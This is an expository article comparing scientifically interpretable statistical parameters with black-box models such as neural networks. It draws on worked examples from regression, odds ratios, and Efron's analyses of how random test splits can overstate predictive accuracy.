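# Scientifically Meaningful Parameters versus Black-Box Models in Statistics

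## Statistical models, their parameters and black boxes

A statistical model is a mathematical description, based on probability, of how a set of data might have come about. Most models contain parameters, which are unknown numbers that the analyst estimates from the data. In some models, a parameter represents a feature of the thing under study, such as the rate at which an infection passes from person to person or the amount by which a drug lowers blood pressure. A scientist can check such a number against theory and compare it with estimates of the same parameter from other studies. Other models, especially neural networks, may predict very well even though their parameters, sometimes billions of them, represent nothing that a scientist can name. Such a model is called a black box because its inputs and outputs are visible but the parts in between have no known interpretation in terms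 of the phenomenon. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers of science disagree about how much this matters and what a scientist should do when the black box predicts better.

### Models, fitting and error

In the textbook definition, given in the University of Bath lecture notes *Statistical models*, a model consists of a set of possible observations, a set of possible parameter values, and a rule that assigns each parameter value a probability distribution over the observations. For ten tosses of a coin, the observations are sequences of heads and tails, and the parameter θ is the chance of heads, between 0 and 1. The rule gives any sequence with h heads the probability θ^h(1−θ)^(10−h). Each value of θ gives a different distribution, so the model is a family of distributions indexed by θ.

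This definition does not require the index to mean anything. θ³ would label the same family of coins just as well as θ, although θ is the more natural quantity to report. In *The algebra and machine representation of statistical models*, Patterson (2020) notes that an analyst can always relabel the parameters by an invertible transformation, and criticizes the formal definition for reducing every model to a black box that turns parameters into distributions.

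Fitting a model means using data to choose a parameter value. The commonest method, maximum likelihood, picks the value under which the observed data would have been most probable; for seven heads in ten tosses that is 0.7. Another way to fit starts from a loss function, a rule that puts a number on how bad a prediction ŷ is when the outcome turns out to be y. Squared error, (y − ŷ)², is the usual choice for quantities. The analyst then looks for the parameters with the smallest total loss. Often the two methods are the same calculation. If outcomes scatter normally around the predictions with variance σ², the log of the likelihood is

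−(n/2) log(2πσ²) − (1/2σ²) Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

and the predictions enter only through the sum of squares at the end. Making the likelihood as large as possible therefore means making the squared error as small as possible.

Estimates vary from sample to sample, and a confidence interval indicates how much. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that, if the model's assumptions hold, covers the true parameter value in 95% of samples. If the model is badly wrong, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true value.

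Error on the data used for fitting is a poor guide to error on new cases, since a flexible enough model can reproduce every chance feature of the sample. Analysts therefore fit the model on one part of the data, the training set, and compute the loss on the rest, the test set. When data are scarce, they may use cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data, say, serves once as the test set while the model is fitted to the rest. Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, calls the resulting estimate honest but adds that "honest does not mean perfect", because it applies only to future cases that resemble the test cases.

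### Four models

Linear regression, logistic regression, generalised additive models and neural networks all describe the average outcome for a case with inputs x₁, …, xₚ. They differ in the function they use to calculate that average from the inputs.

Linear regression uses a weighted sum:

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ + ε

where ε is random noise, normally distributed around zero. Each coefficient β is the change in the average outcome when its input goes up by one unit and the other inputs stay put. McInerney and Burke (2023), in *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks*, fit such a regression to medical expenses from an American insurance dataset, measured in thousands of dollars. The coefficient for smoking is 23.849. Between a smoker and a non-smoker who match on age, body mass index and the other inputs, the model thus puts a difference of nearly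 $24,000. Each extra year of age adds about $257.

For yes-or-no outcomes a weighted sum will not do as it stands, because it can run below zero or above one. Logistic regression applies the sum to the logarithm of the odds instead. If p is the probability of the outcome, the odds are p/(1−p), so that a probability of 25% corresponds to odds of one to three. The model is

log[p/(1−p)] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ

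Adding one unit to an input adds its coefficient β to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by exp(β), the odds ratio. Efron fits the model to 812 very sick newborns at an African medical facility, 207 of whom died, after rescaling every input to a standard deviation of one. Body weight has a coefficient of −0.488, so one standard deviation of extra weight multiplies the odds of death by about 0.61. For a baby with a 25% risk, the odds fall from 0.33 to 0.20 and the risk to about 17%. An input labelled "resp" has a coefficient of 0.784 and an odds ratio of about 2.2, so a one standard deviation increase would raise the same baby's risk from 25% to 42%. People often misread such an odds ratio as multiplying the risk itself by 2.2, so interpreting even a readable parameter requires knowing its scale.

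Both regressions assume that an input acts at a constant rate over its whole range. The generalised additive model (GAM) drops this assumption and gives each input a smooth curve:

g(average of y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here g is a fixed function, for example the log odds when the outcome is yes or no. Simpson (2025), in *Method*, explains the fitting. Each curve is a weighted sum of simple, fixed functions, and the data determine the weights. With as many of these functions as data points, the curve could pass through every point and would be worthless, so the fitting procedure subtracts a penalty for wiggliness from the log-likelihood. The penalty is proportional to λ∫f″(x)²dx, where the integral adds up the squared curvature along the curve. A large λ flattens the curve towards a straight line, and a small one lets it bend. Modern software chooses λ from the data.

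Simpson's smallest example is the fat content of one cow's milk, week by week. A standard lactation model from 1967 fixes the shape in advance as α · week^δ · exp(κ · week), with three parameters to estimate. The GAM replaces this formula with a flexible curve, a weighted sum of nine basis functions. The weights mean nothing individually, so the analyst plots the curve and interprets that. A GAM is thus interpreted more through its curves than through its parameters. The plots depend on the curves adding up, so the effect of one input cannot vary with the level of another unless the analyst includes a term for the pair. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2026), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, observe that analysts often leave out complex interactions because they are hard to estimate with such curves.

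A neural network needs no such terms. In its simplest form, with one hidden layer of q nodes, the formula is

average of y = φₒ[γ₀ + Σₖ γₖ φₕ(ω₀ₖ + Σⱼ ωⱼₖxⱼ)]

Each hidden node takes a weighted sum of all the inputs and applies a fixed function φₕ, often an S-shaped curve. The output node takes a weighted sum of the hidden nodes' outputs and applies φₒ, which leaves the sum unchanged for a quantity and converts it to a value between zero and one for a probability. With p inputs and q hidden nodes, the network has (p+2)q + 1 parameters, because each hidden node has p incoming weights, an intercept and one outgoing weight, and the output node has an intercept. Deeper networks repeat the step, using each layer's outputs as the next layer's inputs, and the number of parameters grows quickly. Efron trained a deep network with 780,736 parameters, by his software's count, on gene activity in 51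 men.

Even a small network can have unreadable weights, though. McInerney and Burke's network for the insurance data has eight inputs, two hidden nodes and only 21 parameters. Body mass index has a weight of 0.02 into one node and 3.49 into the other, but neither number is an effect in dollars. The effect of the 3.49 weight depends on the node's outgoing weight and on where the node already sits on its S-shaped curve, which depends on all the other inputs. An analyst could also swap the two nodes, along with their weights, without changing any prediction. The notebook page *Partial Identification of Parametric Statistical Models* (2007) defines a model as identifiable if no two parameter settings give the same distribution of observations. A network written this way is therefore not identifiable, regardless of whether its weights have a meaning.

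The network does predict better than the linear regression. With the same inputs, its typical error in cross-validation (the square root of the mean squared error) was about $4,600, compared with $6,100 for the regression. But that difference is specific to this regression, which uses only straight lines and no interactions. McInerney and Burke's plots suggest that age affects smokers' expenses differently from other people's, and an analyst who knew that could add the interaction to a regression by hand.

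### The school-grades example

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, work through a comparison of this sort with an invented researcher, Laura, and real data: 395 mathematics records from two public schools in the Alentejo region of Portugal, with grades from 0 to 20. Laura wants to know how language skills and mathematical skills go together. She starts with a line, and centres the Portuguese grade by subtracting its average, 12.55:

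mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

She can interpret both numbers. A pupil with an average Portuguese grade has a predicted mathematics grade of 10.46 (95% confidence interval 10.05 to 10.88). Pupils one point apart in Portuguese differ by an average of 0.77 points in mathematics (0.63 to 0.91), which is strong evidence that the two grades are associated. It does not show that extra lessons in Portuguese would raise anyone's mathematics grade. Freiesleben and colleagues call a model like this one elementwise representational, meaning that each of its variables, relations and parameters stands for something in the phenomenon.

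Laura then fits a three-layer neural network, and the mean squared error on the test set drops from 16.0 to 8.9. The typical error is now about 3 grade points instead of 4. The parameters are now three tables of weights and three lists of intercepts. A high weight in the first layer may raise the predicted grade, lower it or have no effect, depending on the other parameters. Laura chose the number of layers because it predicted well, and it doesn't correspond to any fact about schools or pupils.

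The fall in test error from 16.0 to 8.9 does not show how much accuracy is lost by keeping a model readable, because Laura changed both the form of the model and the information it used. She gave the line one feature and the network all the available features, among them past class failures, absences, study time and the parents' education. The test errors do not show how much each change contributed. A linear regression on all the features would have had the same information as the network and kept coefficients that Laura could read, and its error might or might not have been close to 8.9. Freiesleben and colleagues, who say openly that they simplify, use the example to show what happens to the parameters, and it does that well.

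### Three aims

Whether the loss of readable parameters matters depends on what the analyst wants. Efron distinguishes prediction, estimation and attribution, and illustrates all three with a single model fitted to the newborn data. For prediction, he forecasts death whenever the fitted probability exceeds 0.25, and this rule is wrong for 18% of the babies. Estimation gives the size of a quantity, such as the coefficient for body weight, which is −0.488 with a standard error of 0.163. Attribution identifies which variables matter for the outcome. In this model, six of the eleven inputs have coefficients that differ significantly from zero. A doctor may need only the forecast, while a scientist studying why newborns die needs the other results.

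Efron argues that prediction is the easiest of these tasks, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose there are 25 observations from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and variance 1. The sample average estimates μ with an expected squared error of 1/25, or 0.04. The sample median's error is 1.57 times as large, about 0.063. If the task is instead to predict a 26th observation, that observation varies around μ with variance 1 whatever the analyst does, so the expected errors are 1.04 and 1.063, and the median is only 2% worse. The noise in the outcome is much larger than the difference between a good estimate and a mediocre one, so a low prediction error is weak evidence that a model has got the underlying quantities right.

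In *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About*, Athey and Imbens (2019) write that econometricians begin by specifying the quantity they want to learn, often a parameter of a model, while machine learning researchers develop algorithms, typically to predict or classify.

### What the dispute is about

Neural networks are themselves "a special case of statistical models", as Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, writes in *Neural nets vs. regression models* (2019). He says they differ in how they are fitted. Many quite different settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, so people use approximate methods and judge the result by its predictive accuracy. In *Generalized linear neural network models* (2025), Bob Carpenter shows how to replace the weighted sum in a regression with a network while keeping the same probability distribution for the outcome.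 McInerney and Burke do this when they treat expenses as normally distributed around the network's output. The result is a family of distributions indexed by parameters, which fully meets the textbook definition of a statistical model. Carpenter grants, however, that the network's parameters "don't have natural interpretations", whereas a regression coefficient gives the rate at which the weighted sum changes with its input.

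Statisticians disagree about what parameters are for. McCullagh (2002), in *What is a statistical model?*, holds that applied statisticians have always expected a parameter to have a well-defined meaning, and that most formal theories leave this requirement out. Vaccarino (2026), in *Statistical models as natural transformations*, adds that the usual definition cannot express the requirement that a parameter keep its meaning when a study's design changes. Others put accuracy first, as Leo Breiman did in his 2001 essay on the "two cultures" of statistics, because they consider a readable model that predicts badly a poor guide to nature. A third group denies that anyone has to choose. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2020), in *Discussion of "Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution" by Bradley Efron*, see "more of a continuum" between old and new methods, and Freiesleben and colleagues argue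 that a scientist can learn about the world from a network whose individual weights mean nothing, by querying the model as a whole in well-chosen ways.

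## What makes a parameter scientifically meaningful

A scientifically meaningful parameter represents an identifiable feature of the phenomenon and keeps that meaning from one study to the next. A parameter can meet either requirement without meeting the other, and researchers have mostly worked on the two separately. The statistician David Cox, and later Freiesleben and colleagues, asked what a number in a model refers to, while McCullagh asked whether it still refers to the same thing when the study changes.

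### Cox and Wermuth's requirements

In a comment published with Breiman's *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Cox listed what he wanted from a statistical model, taking the list from his 1996 book with Nanny Wermuth. A model should connect with background knowledge and earlier work, and give some indication of a process that could have generated the data. Each primary parameter should have a clear subject-matter interpretation. The model should also describe the haphazard part of the data well enough for the analyst to judge precision, and it should fit adequately.

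The usual model of radioactive decay meets all five requirements. If a sample starts with N₀ atoms, about N₀ · exp(−λt) remain after time t. The formula follows from a simple process in which every surviving atom has the same chance of decaying in the next moment, whatever its age. The parameter λ is the decay rate. With λ = 0.69 per hour, half the remaining atoms decay each hour, and a laboratory can compare that figure with published values for the same isotope. Because the atoms decay independently, the process also determines how much the counts should vary between runs. The curve fits real decay counts very well.

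A quadratic curve can fit almost as well. Over the first hour, 100 − 67.2t + 17.2t² gives the percentage of atoms remaining to within 0.2 percentage points, an error too small to distinguish from random error in a sample of a few thousand atoms. But the quadratic's coefficients apply only to that hour. Fitting the second hour, with t starting again at zero, gives 50 − 33.6t + 8.6t². Every coefficient is halved, while λ is still 0.69.

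One reason to put fit last is that models with very different parameters can fit the same data, so a good fit cannot show that a parameter stands for anything. Cox put it last because he thought the crucial step in an analysis was to choose a model that translates the scientific question into a form for analysis. He preferred a rough answer to the right question over an exact answer to the wrong one, and wrote that fit "is not the primary basis for model choice". The fit must still be "adequate", because the parameters of a model that plainly contradicts the data describe nothing. Cox also granted that a purely empirical predictor may be the better choice for tasks such as short-term economic forecasting, though he trusted such predictors less once conditions change.

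Cox (2007), in *Applied Statistics*, wrote that each research question should have a parameter of interest that answers it. That parameter should have a clear interpretation, for instance as a rate of change or a contrast between groups, and should largely keep that interpretation when the analyst changes the model slightly. For nuisance parameters, which a model needs but which answer no question of interest, he gave more weight to whether the fitting procedure converges reliably. Reid and Cox (2015), in *On some principles of statistical inference*, likewise held that statisticians express their conclusions primarily through interpretable parameters.

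### Elementwise representation

Elementwise representation, which Laura's line had and her network lacked, is a stricter standard than Cox's because it covers every parameter, even those nobody has a question about. For Freiesleben and colleagues, variables represent components of the phenomenon, relations between variables represent dependencies between those components, and parameters represent properties of the dependencies. Their example is Newton's formula for the attraction between two bodies, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where the variables are the force, the two masses and the distance. The formula relates the force to the masses and the distance, and G represents the strength of the attraction. A physicist can translate any of these symbols into a statement about the bodies.

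Scientists build models with meaningful parameters by choosing a few variables on the basis of theory and restricting the possible relations between them. When they find an element without meaning, they either interpret it or remove it. If another aspect of the phenomenon turns out to matter, they extend the model and keep most of the old parts. This takes background knowledge, which may be missing for a little-studied phenomenon.

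Many useful models can meet Cox's standard without being elementwise representational. Suppose a regression for blood pressure contains one coefficient for a drug and a flexible curve for age, like the curve for the cow's milk. The model can meet Cox's standard because the drug coefficient answers the research question, but the weights behind the curve keep the model from being elementwise representational. Cox's standard is more useful to someone who only wants to know about the drug. Elementwise representation, the stricter standard, matters to a scientist who wants to change one part of the model and work out what the same change would do in the world.

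Some methods of training neural networks make the stricter standard harder to meet. Dropout, for example, switches off nodes at random during training so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. Freiesleben and colleagues also show a node in an image-recognition network that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. Other nodes do respond to one recognizable thing, so researchers have to examine a given network to find out how far they can interpret its nodes.

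### Keeping the same meaning when the study changes

Laura's line for the school grades had an intercept of 10.46 and a slope of 0.77. Both numbers describe the pupils, but a change in the study can affect them differently. Suppose that a third school follows the same line but has stronger pupils, with an average Portuguese grade of 14.55 instead of 12.55. Laura centres the grades on the new average and fits again. The slope is still 0.77, but the intercept is now 12.00, because it is the predicted mathematics grade of an average pupil and the average pupil has changed. Pupils with the same Portuguese grade still have the same predicted mathematics grade in all three schools, so comparing 10.46 with 12.00 could wrongly suggest that the third school teaches mathematics better.

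McCullagh developed a general theory that deals with this kind of failure. In this theory, a model is a rule that gives a family of distributions for every possible design, not just for one study. A design specifies which units (pupils, patients, plots of land) a study includes and what inputs each unit has. The families must be consistent with one another, so if an analyst takes the model for all 395 pupils and ignores 95 of them, the result must be the model for a study of the other 300, with the same parameter values. A quantity that carries over consistently between designs is "natural", and McCullagh holds that inference is meaningful only for natural parameters. *Rejoinder to the discussants* (2026) gives the simple example that statisticians do not believe a parameter changes its value when the data set grows from 100 observations to 101.

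Vaccarino applies the condition to familiar quantities. In a comparison of several treatments, the group means and the error variance satisfy it. An intercept that depends on the sample average fails, and the statistician Tue Tjur used this example in his discussion of McCullagh's paper. Laura can easily fix this by centring the grades at a fixed value. If she uses 12, the intercept is 10.04 in every school.

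The correlation coefficient also fails, because it depends on how widely the inputs vary in a particular study. Suppose the line has a slope of 0.77 and the scatter around it has a variance of 16. The correlation between the two grades is then 0.50 if the Portuguese grades have a standard deviation of 3, but 0.28 in a more uniform group with a standard deviation of 1.5. Vaccarino's example from machine learning is a procedure that turns scores into probabilities by dividing each score by the total over the sample. Removing one person then changes everyone else's probabilities.

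A parameter can keep its meaning when its numerical value changes, as long as a known rule converts the old value to the new one. An analyst who switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies a slope per degree by five ninths. The forum post *Assign probabilities functorially* uses such conversions to explain McCullagh's idea. For example, the probability that a temperature exceeds 0 °C must equal the probability that it exceeds 32 °F.

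A parameter can also have different values in different populations. In *Category Theory and Statistics Working Group*, Marriott (2020) imagines a trial that recruits patients from one hospital in Toronto, although the researchers want to know how well the treatment works for all patients with the disease. McCullagh's theory requires the model to extend to those other patients before researchers use it to draw conclusions about them. The difference in one-year recovery between the new treatment and the current best one does extend, since the same comparison makes sense in any hospital, but the effect of sleeping in ward 3 does not. Researchers would still need data to learn whether the difference in recovery is equally large elsewhere.

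McCullagh's condition, however, is too weak to define scientific meaning. Vaccarino's proof that linear regression satisfies it assumes that units vary independently and that each unit's distribution depends on the design only through that unit's own inputs. Both assumptions also hold for McInerney and Burke's network for the insurance data, so ignoring some customers leaves the model for the rest unchanged, including its weights. The network therefore satisfies the condition even though its weights cannot be interpreted in dollars. The condition can rule a parameter out, but a parameter that satisfies it must also represent something in the phenomenon to be scientifically meaningful.

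### A scale of meaning

Parameters can be ranked roughly by how much their circumstances can change before their value or meaning changes. Physical constants rank highest. Newton's G is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in SI units for both a falling apple and the moons of Jupiter. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, point out that gravitational forces are directly proportional to G. A physicist can therefore say roughly how a system would behave if G were larger, without a detailed calculation.

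Another kind of meaningful parameter is the rate of a process, such as the recovery rate in an epidemic model. A rate of 0.2 per day means that people stay infectious for five days on average, which doctors can check by following patients, without any data on the epidemic as a whole. The rate differs between diseases, and a new drug may change it, but its meaning is the same in every outbreak.

A causal effect depends more on context. If 70% of patients in a randomized trial recover on a new treatment and 60% on the old one, the effect is 10 percentage points for those patients, at that dose and over that period. A trial comparing the new treatment with a placebo would estimate a different quantity.

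Laura's slope of 0.77 is a descriptive contrast. It summarizes how pupils in two schools differ, whatever the cause, so a slope of 0.3 in another country would not contradict it.

Network weights rank lowest, such as the 3.49 that connects body mass index to one hidden node in the insurance network. If an analyst retrains the network from a different random start, the weight on that connection may be quite different while the predictions stay about the same.

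Many parameters fall between these steps. Cosmologists describe the density of dark matter around galaxies with empirical formulas whose free parameters they often calibrate to simulations. Gambhir and colleagues note that cosmologists know how each parameter shapes the curve but cannot explain why the curve has that form. Such a parameter ranks above a contrast in a single sample, since similar curves recur across simulations, but below a rate in a known process. A higher-ranked parameter is not more useful for every purpose. For example, a hospital choosing between two treatments needs the causal effect for patients like its own.

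### Properties that people confuse with meaning

People also call a model interpretable because it has few parameters (simplicity), ignores most of the available inputs (sparsity), or lets a person follow every step from input to output (transparency). Others mean that its parameters show what an intervention would do (causality), or that different parameter values imply different data (identifiability). None of these properties is necessary or sufficient for scientific meaning.

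| Property | The property without meaning | Meaning without the property |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | One long decimal that stores every outcome in a data set | The physical constants in a large simulation of the universe |
| Sparsity | A regression that keeps 3 genes out of 10,000, and 3 different ones in the next sample | A separate average for each of 200 schools |
| Transparency | A network with 21 weights, small enough to calculate by hand | The force constants in a nuclear model that takes days to run |
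| Causality | The effect, in a randomized trial, of a "wellness programme" that each clinic designed for itself | The share of a population that carries a virus |
| Identifiability | The nine weights behind the milk curve | The number of infections and the share that doctors report, when the data show only the product of the two |

The decimal in the first row stores each outcome as two digits. Grades of 11, 14 and 9 become 0.111409, a single parameter that reproduces every grade in the data but does not help predict the next pupil's. Cox made the related point that the simplest form that captures a research question need not be the model with the fewest adjustable parameters. He also thought it would be absurd to drop the variable a study set out to investigate because its estimated effect was not significant, but an automatic search for a sparse model can easily drop it for that reason.

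Recent definitions from physics use "interpretability" for different items on this list. For Gambhir and colleagues, it concerns a model's structure, specifically whether a person can understand or approximate how the model gets from inputs to outputs. On this definition, Newton's law is equally interpretable whether G is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ or 1, since its form is the same. They use "explainability" for the further step of connecting the structure with existing knowledge in the field. Cook (2026), in *Parametric Matrix Models for Emulation in Nuclear and Many-Body Physics*, calls a model interpretable if its parts and parameters have meaning in the system it describes, beyond their role in the model itself. By this standard, a network that predicts the binding energies of nuclei is hardly interpretable, because its parameters match no physical constant or process. Cook's interpretability is therefore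 close to Gambhir and colleagues' explainability, and both resemble elementwise representation.

Neither definition requires a parameter to keep its meaning from one study to another. Explainability is also a doubtful test of meaning, because it depends on what scientists know at the time. Physicists measured half-lives from about 1900 and used them to tell radioactive substances apart, more than twenty years before quantum mechanics explained alpha decay. λ was already a stable property of each substance, so a parameter can be meaningful before anyone can explain its value.

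### The odds ratio as a test case

Medical researchers often report a treatment's effect as an odds ratio, the multiplier that logistic regression provides. Suppose a population consists of two halves, and a coin toss decides who receives a treatment. The treatment raises the probability of recovery, which epidemiologists call the risk, from 0.5 to 0.8 in one half and from 0.2 to 0.5 in the other.

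| | Risk if untreated | Risk if treated | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.60 | 4.00 |
| Second half | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| Everyone | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 1.86 | 3.45 |

The odds ratio is 4 in each half but 3.45 for everyone together. The coin toss rules out confounding, which would mean that treated and untreated people differ in some other way that affects recovery. The difference comes from how the two halves are combined. Treatment adds log 4 to the log odds in both halves, so averaging the log odds across halves and converting back to risks would give overall risks of 0.33 and 0.67, with an odds ratio of 4. But the risk in a whole population is the average of the probabilities, which gives 0.35 and 0.65. These are closer together, so the odds ratio is smaller. Statisticians call this property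 non-collapsibility.

A logistic regression on treatment and group would give an odds ratio of 4, a regression on treatment alone would give 3.45, and both would be correct. The first compares treated and untreated people in the same group, while the second compares the whole population with and without treatment and depends on the mix of groups. In a town where 90% of people were in the first group, the second odds ratio would be 3.78, even though the treatment had the same effect within each group.

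The first group's odds ratio of 4 could also change if a study recorded another variable. Suppose that half the people in the group carry a gene that gives them an untreated risk of 0.8, while the others have an untreated risk of 0.2. If the odds ratio were about 7 in both carriers and non-carriers, the group's overall risks would still be 0.5 untreated and 0.8 treated, but a study that recorded the gene would report about 7 instead of 4.

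The odds ratio of a treatment has a definite meaning only when the researcher specifies which inputs the model includes and, for an overall figure, which population it describes. Without those details, it fails Cox's requirement that an interpretation survive perturbation of the model, because even adding an input unrelated to who received the treatment can change the odds ratio. In a linear regression, adding such an input would leave the treatment coefficient unchanged apart from sampling error.

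This result is compatible with Vaccarino's proof that logistic regression satisfies McCullagh's condition. The proof covers designs that contain different people but use the recorded inputs in the same way. It does not cover the case where researchers stop recording an input and average over it, which changes the odds ratio.

The risk difference does better in this example. For the whole population it is always a weighted average of the differences in the groups, so it cannot fall outside their range as the odds ratio did. It also converts directly into a number of people, here 300 extra recoveries for every 1,000 treated. But a difference of 0.3 cannot hold for everyone. Someone whose chance of recovery without treatment is 0.9 cannot gain another 0.3, whereas an odds ratio of 4 would raise that chance to 0.97. Cox noted that counts of people add up, unlike log rates, but he thought the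 choice between absolute and relative measures should depend on evidence about which is more stable across populations. He also found tables of logistic coefficients often "quite unenlightening", because it is hard to tell from them how a realistic change in an input would alter the probability of the outcome.

The right comparison depends on who will use it. A patient who knows which half she belongs to should look at the risks for that half. A health ministry considering the treatment for everyone needs the figures for the whole population. In a conference talk, Reid (2024) relayed a suggestion that such overall effects may be more relevant for policy.

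### Coefficients that depend on the other inputs

Linear coefficients also change when an analyst adds inputs related to the old ones. Suppose that each past class failure lowers a pupil's mathematics grade by 2 points, and that pupils who are one point better in Portuguese have 0.1 fewer failures on average. Adding failures to Laura's regression would then reduce the slope for Portuguese from 0.77 to 0.57. The difference of 0.20, which is 2 times 0.1, is the part of the old slope that came from differences in past failures.

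The slope of 0.77 is the predicted difference in mathematics grade between pupils who differ by one point in Portuguese and in whatever tends to go with it. The slope of 0.57 is the predicted difference between pupils who differ by one point in Portuguese but have failed the same number of classes. Neither is a correction of the other, because they answer different questions. 0.77 answers Laura's question about how the two skills go together. A teacher who wants to know whether Portuguese grades help predict mathematics grades beyond a pupil's record of failures should use 0.57. A coefficient that changes with the other inputs can be meaningful in every version of the model, but a report that gives only "the effect of Portuguese" doesn't tell readers which question it answers.

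When a regression has many inputs, a coefficient may describe a comparison that is impossible in reality. For example, a regression for blood pressure might include height, weight and body mass index, which is weight divided by height squared. The coefficient for weight is usually read as the difference in blood pressure between two people who have the same height and body mass index but different weights. No such people can exist, but the software will still report a coefficient and a confidence interval.

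## Why accurate prediction may not amount to scientific knowledge

Since the individual weights of a neural network represent nothing that a scientist can name, the case for using a network rests mainly on its low error on a test set. Critics doubt that a low test error amounts to scientific knowledge, even if no readable model can match it. Their argument has three premises:

1. Scientific claims should hold under conditions that differ from those in which researchers collected the data.
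2. A randomly chosen test set comes from the same conditions as the training set, so a low test error is no evidence about other conditions.
3. If nobody can say what the parts of a model stand for, nobody has a reason to expect the model to work under other conditions.

An epidemic model may have one parameter for the contact rate and another for the recovery rate, which might be 0.2 per day. If a city closes its schools, people meet less often, but those who fall ill recover no faster. A modeller can therefore lower the contact rate, leave the recovery rate at 0.2, and forecast the effect of the closures even if the data include none. Someone with a neural network fitted to the same case counts would not know which weights to change.

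### Like conditions and changed conditions

In his comment on Breiman's essay, Cox accepted purely empirical predictors for new cases that arise in situations "directly similar" to those behind the data, though even this went "somewhat against the grain". One of his examples was real-time flood forecasting. A river authority forecasting tomorrow's water level has records of earlier floods on the same river and learns within a day whether the forecast was right. It mainly has to check that the predictor stays accurate and recalibrate it occasionally.

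People often want predictions for conditions quite unlike those in the data. Cox asked how the epidemic of variant CJD would develop in the United Kingdom. People caught this fatal brain disease from infected cattle, but symptoms take years to appear, so the cases known in 2001 did not show how many people were already infected or when they would fall ill. He also asked what would happen to cancer rates in the United States if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Doctors X-ray people partly because they are ill, so a model could predict cancer very well from patients' X-ray records and still be wrong about the effect of taking fewer X-rays. A parameter for the number of extra cancers per unit of radiation would answer the question more directly, if researchers could estimate it.

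Breiman quoted this passage in his rejoinder and added "I agree." He also accepted that when a policy decision cannot wait and data are scarce, it is reasonable to build a model from the available data, common sense and knowledge of the subject. But he objected that Cox saw no use for black boxes beyond short-term forecasting and ignored fields such as pattern recognition, where they had become fundamental. The two men therefore disagreed mainly about how many important problems involve changed conditions.

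### What a random test set can hide

If conditions changed while researchers were collecting the data, choosing the test set at random can hide the change, because it puts early and late cases into both the training set and the test set.

Efron shows how much this can matter with data on the activity of 6,033 genes in 102 men, 52 of whom had prostate cancer. He randomly divided the men into a training set and a test set of 51 each and fitted a random forest, which grows many decision trees, each on a random resample of the training data. Each tree sorts the men by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain gene is more active than some threshold, and the forest predicts by majority vote of the trees. The forest classified 50 of the 51 test men correctly, an error rate of 2%. Efron repeated the random division 100 times and considers the average error rate of 3.7% a better estimate.

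Efron then trained the random forest on the men with the lowest patient numbers and tested it on those with the highest, keeping the same mix of patients and healthy men in each set. The error rate rose to 24%, or 12 men out of 51, whereas the worst of the random divisions had produced seven mistakes. The error rate for boosting, which adds up many very small trees, rose from 4% to 28%. Efron suspects that the men joined the study in numerical order and that laboratory methods changed slightly during it. The evidence for this is incomplete, because one of the main patterns of gene activity rose with patient number among the healthy men but not among the patients. He writes that he would worry about recommending the prediction rule with the 2% error rate to a friend concerned about prostate cancer.

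Efron showed how such a failure can happen by simulating a study in which the cause was known. One subject arrives each day for 400 days, alternately from a treatment and a control group, and the study measures 200 genes. Most genes are unrelated to treatment most of the time, but each gene has on average one active episode of 30 days, during which its activity differs by four standard deviations between the groups. A coin toss decides which group has the higher activity. About 15 genes are active on a typical day, enough to tell the groups apart.

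A random forest had an error of 19% on 80 randomly chosen test subjects, but about 45%, barely better than guessing, when the test set was the last 80 subjects. The differences it used to tell the groups apart were real but temporary. In the random split, most test days fall within episodes that also appear in the training data. In the last 80 days, most of the active episodes are new, and a gene that was higher in treated subjects in March may be lower in them in December.

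Yu and Barter (2020), in *The Data Science Process*, a published discussion of Efron's paper, agree that randomly dividing data into training and test sets can give a far too optimistic estimate of accuracy. But they conclude that a test set should represent the data on which people will later use the algorithm. Efron makes a similar suggestion. Astronomers want to estimate the brightness of very distant supernovas from nearer ones, so he proposes testing the prediction rule on the most distant supernovas in the data.

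Better test sets answer part of the critics' argument, because a black box that passes such a test has predicted accurately under at least one change. But a test set can only contain changes that have already happened somewhere in the data. For example, no way of splitting existing patient records would reproduce a general 10% cut in X-rays.

### What prediction forgives

Good predictions may also reveal little about the phenomenon under the original conditions. After fitting the forest to the prostate data, Efron ranked the genes by how much they had contributed to it, and only 348 of the 6,033 had contributed at all. He removed the top gene and fitted a new forest, which made no errors on the random test set. He kept removing genes and refitting until all 348 were gone, and the forest still made no errors, now using 364 other genes. When he removed those too, the new forest made one error.

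A scientist would therefore be wrong to conclude that the first 348 genes are the ones that matter in prostate cancer. Many genes are evidently weakly connected with the disease, and many different combinations of them predict it almost perfectly. This is convenient for diagnosis, but it does not help identify which genes a biologist should study.

Prediction can succeed where the other tasks fail because it forgives poor estimation. In Efron's example with 25 observations, the sample median was 57% worse than the sample average as an estimate of the mean μ, but only 2% worse as a prediction of one new observation. The gap widens if the task is to predict the average of m new observations. The expected squared errors are then

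sample average: 1/m + 1/25

sample median: 1/m + 1.57/25

The first term is the noise in the new observations, and it shrinks as m grows. The median is 16% worse for predicting the average of ten new observations and 46% worse for predicting the average of a hundred. Estimating μ is the limiting case, where the noise vanishes and the median is the full 57% worse. A doctor making a forecast for one patient loses little accuracy by using a poor estimate, but a health service forecasting the average for 10,000 patients loses almost as much as a scientist estimating μ itself.

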